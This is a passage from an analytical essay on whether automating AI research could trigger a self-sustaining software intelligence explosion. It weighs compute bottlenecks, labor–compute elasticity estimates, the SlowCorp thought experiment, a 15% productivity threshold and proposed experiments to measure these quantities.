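The objection is that the laboratory will also use the better algorithms in its final run, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same relative to that run, as Whitfill and Wu point out. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of a laboratory's compute, which would raise x in the formula for E. He also says that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments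 were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, but he says it didn't.

The historical argument is strong, but algorithmic progress is hard to measure separately from growth in compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capabilities are

$$C = \min(A,T)\times T$$

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If A is already larger than T, better algorithms bring no benefit until the laboratory gets more chips. From outside, progress would look steady as long as compute kept growing, and it would stop soon after compute did. The finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the largest gains depend on scale makes something like this plausible, though in a milder form.

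Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university groups do now. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

Davidson also argues that the low elasticities imply an implausibly low ceiling on the speed of progress. At ρ = −0.4, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times faster. He finds any ceiling below 10 times implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, since such researchers could optimize every part of the software, stop failing runs early and design much better tests. He therefore thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. But this argument depends on intuitions about the very question in dispute. Several of the researchers Forethought interviewed estimated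 speedups well below 10 times for a 900-fold increase in labor, even with compute still growing.

He adds that a laboratory needs only one way around the shortage. Fine-tuning takes little compute, and so does scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and divides up its tasks. If progress through large experiments stalls, agents can work on these instead. This would help for a while, but it's uncertain how far a laboratory could get without improving the underlying model.

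Davidson's conclusion is more cautious than his arguments suggest. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. If ρ is between −0.2 and 0, he expects the bottleneck to matter little at first and a lot later.

### A laboratory with one week

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approach the problem from the other side. They ask how much worse a laboratory would do if its labor became scarcer, and imagine three companies with the same total compute:

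| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | the median at frontier laboratories | the usual mix after rapid hiring | the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

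AutomatedCorp stands for a laboratory whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in each calendar year.

SlowCorp has a huge number of chips but only a week to decide what to run on them. Its staff would hardly have time to look at one set of results before choosing the next experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar and adds even more people, so Greenblatt and Lifland expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp. Their best guess is 20 times.

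By this argument, anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but that AutomatedCorp would gain almost nothing needs to explain why the two steps differ. The production function provides one explanation. SlowCorp has 250 times less labor than NormalCorp, with 50 times less time and 5 times fewer people. At an elasticity of 0.71 with equal weights, this makes research 57 times slower, while 250 times more labor would make it only 4.4 times faster. At an elasticity of 1, the slowdown and the speedup would both be about 16-fold.

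Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate the same point with wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps. They doubt that the comparison applies to AI, because it requires today's mix of labor and compute to be near the point where extra labor stops being useful. Research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and this enormous change in the mix has not made either input useless. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have as many chips. These aliens could conclude, just as confidently, that workers as fast as humans would be wasted.

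A commenter on the essay objected that compute is again the wrong thing to count. If researchers had been forbidden to run anything larger than AlexNet after 2012, more chips might well have stopped helping. But experiments grew along with compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never increased by seven orders of magnitude. On this view, there is no historical evidence of what happens when labor grows but the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't.

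A reply in the same discussion suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, perhaps a thousandth of what its compute would allow, and run many experiments near that size. By the reply's estimate, the company would lose a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress, which it would soon make up by moving 20 times faster. This seems a good answer as long as useful methods show some effect at the smaller size. The commenter doubted that they always would, and asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models through experiments on models the size of GPT-2.

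Even when they argue about labor, the two sides disagree mostly about how much can be learned about a large run from a small one. Abundant labor can replace chips if x can keep rising, but any limit on x also limits the value of extra labor. Porian and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla rule from small models, which suggests that careful work by human researchers can raise x considerably. But some faults, such as the surge in hyper-connections, appeared only in much larger models.

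### A 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, leave the shape of the production function open. They ask how much better research gets when models improve by a small amount, and whether that is enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if

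$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times \varepsilon_{R,C}\times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio of their growth rates, g_A/g_R, is about 1. This means that each doubling of research effort has coincided with roughly a doubling of algorithmic efficiency.

The last factor, ε_C,A, measures how much better algorithms improve a model. Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate ε_C,A at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. This assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling compute, and likewise for any other factor.

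The middle factor, ε_R,C, is how much each additional point increases research effort. For the product to exceed 1, ε_R,C must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that rate, the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency are just enough to double research effort, which keeps efficiency doubling at the same pace. At a higher rate, each doubling is faster than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach this threshold it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

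They estimate the actual figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers roughly no benefit at the earlier date and a fourfold benefit at the later one, as in Anthropic's survey. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. An average of 15% per point would have required a benefit of more than ninefold.

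Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, because employees overestimate their gains and human labor is only part of research effort. In addition, the survey asked about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. But they also believe the benefit per point is rising, which an average across 16 points hides, so the average could understate how close the latest models are to the threshold.

The threshold is equally uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year across all stages of training. With that figure and the same growth in research effort as before, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But if OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding inference means that research effort now grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, the original threshold would double to 31%. The calculation shows which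 numbers matter, but it can't show whether a self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Agents help most where a program can check the result, such as making existing code run faster. Suppose training has two parts, each using half of the compute, and agents can improve only one. Even if they reduce that part's compute to almost nothing, the total only halves, and further progress depends on the other part. Some improvements also have natural limits. For example, code that runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast.

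METR has some direct evidence of diminishing returns. It gave agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train fastest. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress roughly stopped in the low thousands of dollars per run. METR estimates that people keep finding improvements for about $2,500 of labor per 1% of speed. In this case the agents seem to have run out of good ideas before they ran out of compute, which neither side of the dispute about chips would have predicted. But this is a single small task, and the agents' results come from one run.

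### Experiments that could decide it

A laboratory could measure the elasticity directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and comparing their progress. Whitfill and Wu plan such randomized trials. Cunningham and colleagues consider them informative but expensive, and suggest replacing some of the human labor with AI labor. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

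With equal weights, doubling labor alone makes research 1.33 times faster at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.47 times faster at 2.58. Nobody can judge a research team's speed from memory accurately enough to tell these apart. A survey of managers could reveal an elasticity close to zero, because they would then say that more researchers wouldn't help at all, but it couldn't distinguish between most other values.

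A very large increase in labor would show how easily labor can substitute for compute. With 100 times the labor and the same compute, research would become 3.9 times faster at an elasticity of substitution of 0.71, 10 times faster at 1, and 35 times faster at 2.58. A laboratory can't give a team 100 times as many people, but it can give the team 100 times as many agents. To measure the elasticity this way, it would have to count the chips that run the agents separately from the chips used for experiments. The agents would also have to be good enough that a lack of ideas isn't mistaken for a lack of compute.

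To settle the argument about near-frontier experiments, the trial would also need a test at full scale. One group of agents could be limited to models a thousandth of the target size, while another had the same total compute but was allowed some larger runs. The laboratory would then train large models with each group's best methods. Only a company with a great deal of compute could run this test, and it would have to use some of that compute to check methods it expected to be worse.

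Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI inference, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public figures for how much laboratories spend on inference for research. Outsiders can see that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but without those figures they can't work out how many experiments the company gave up to run it.
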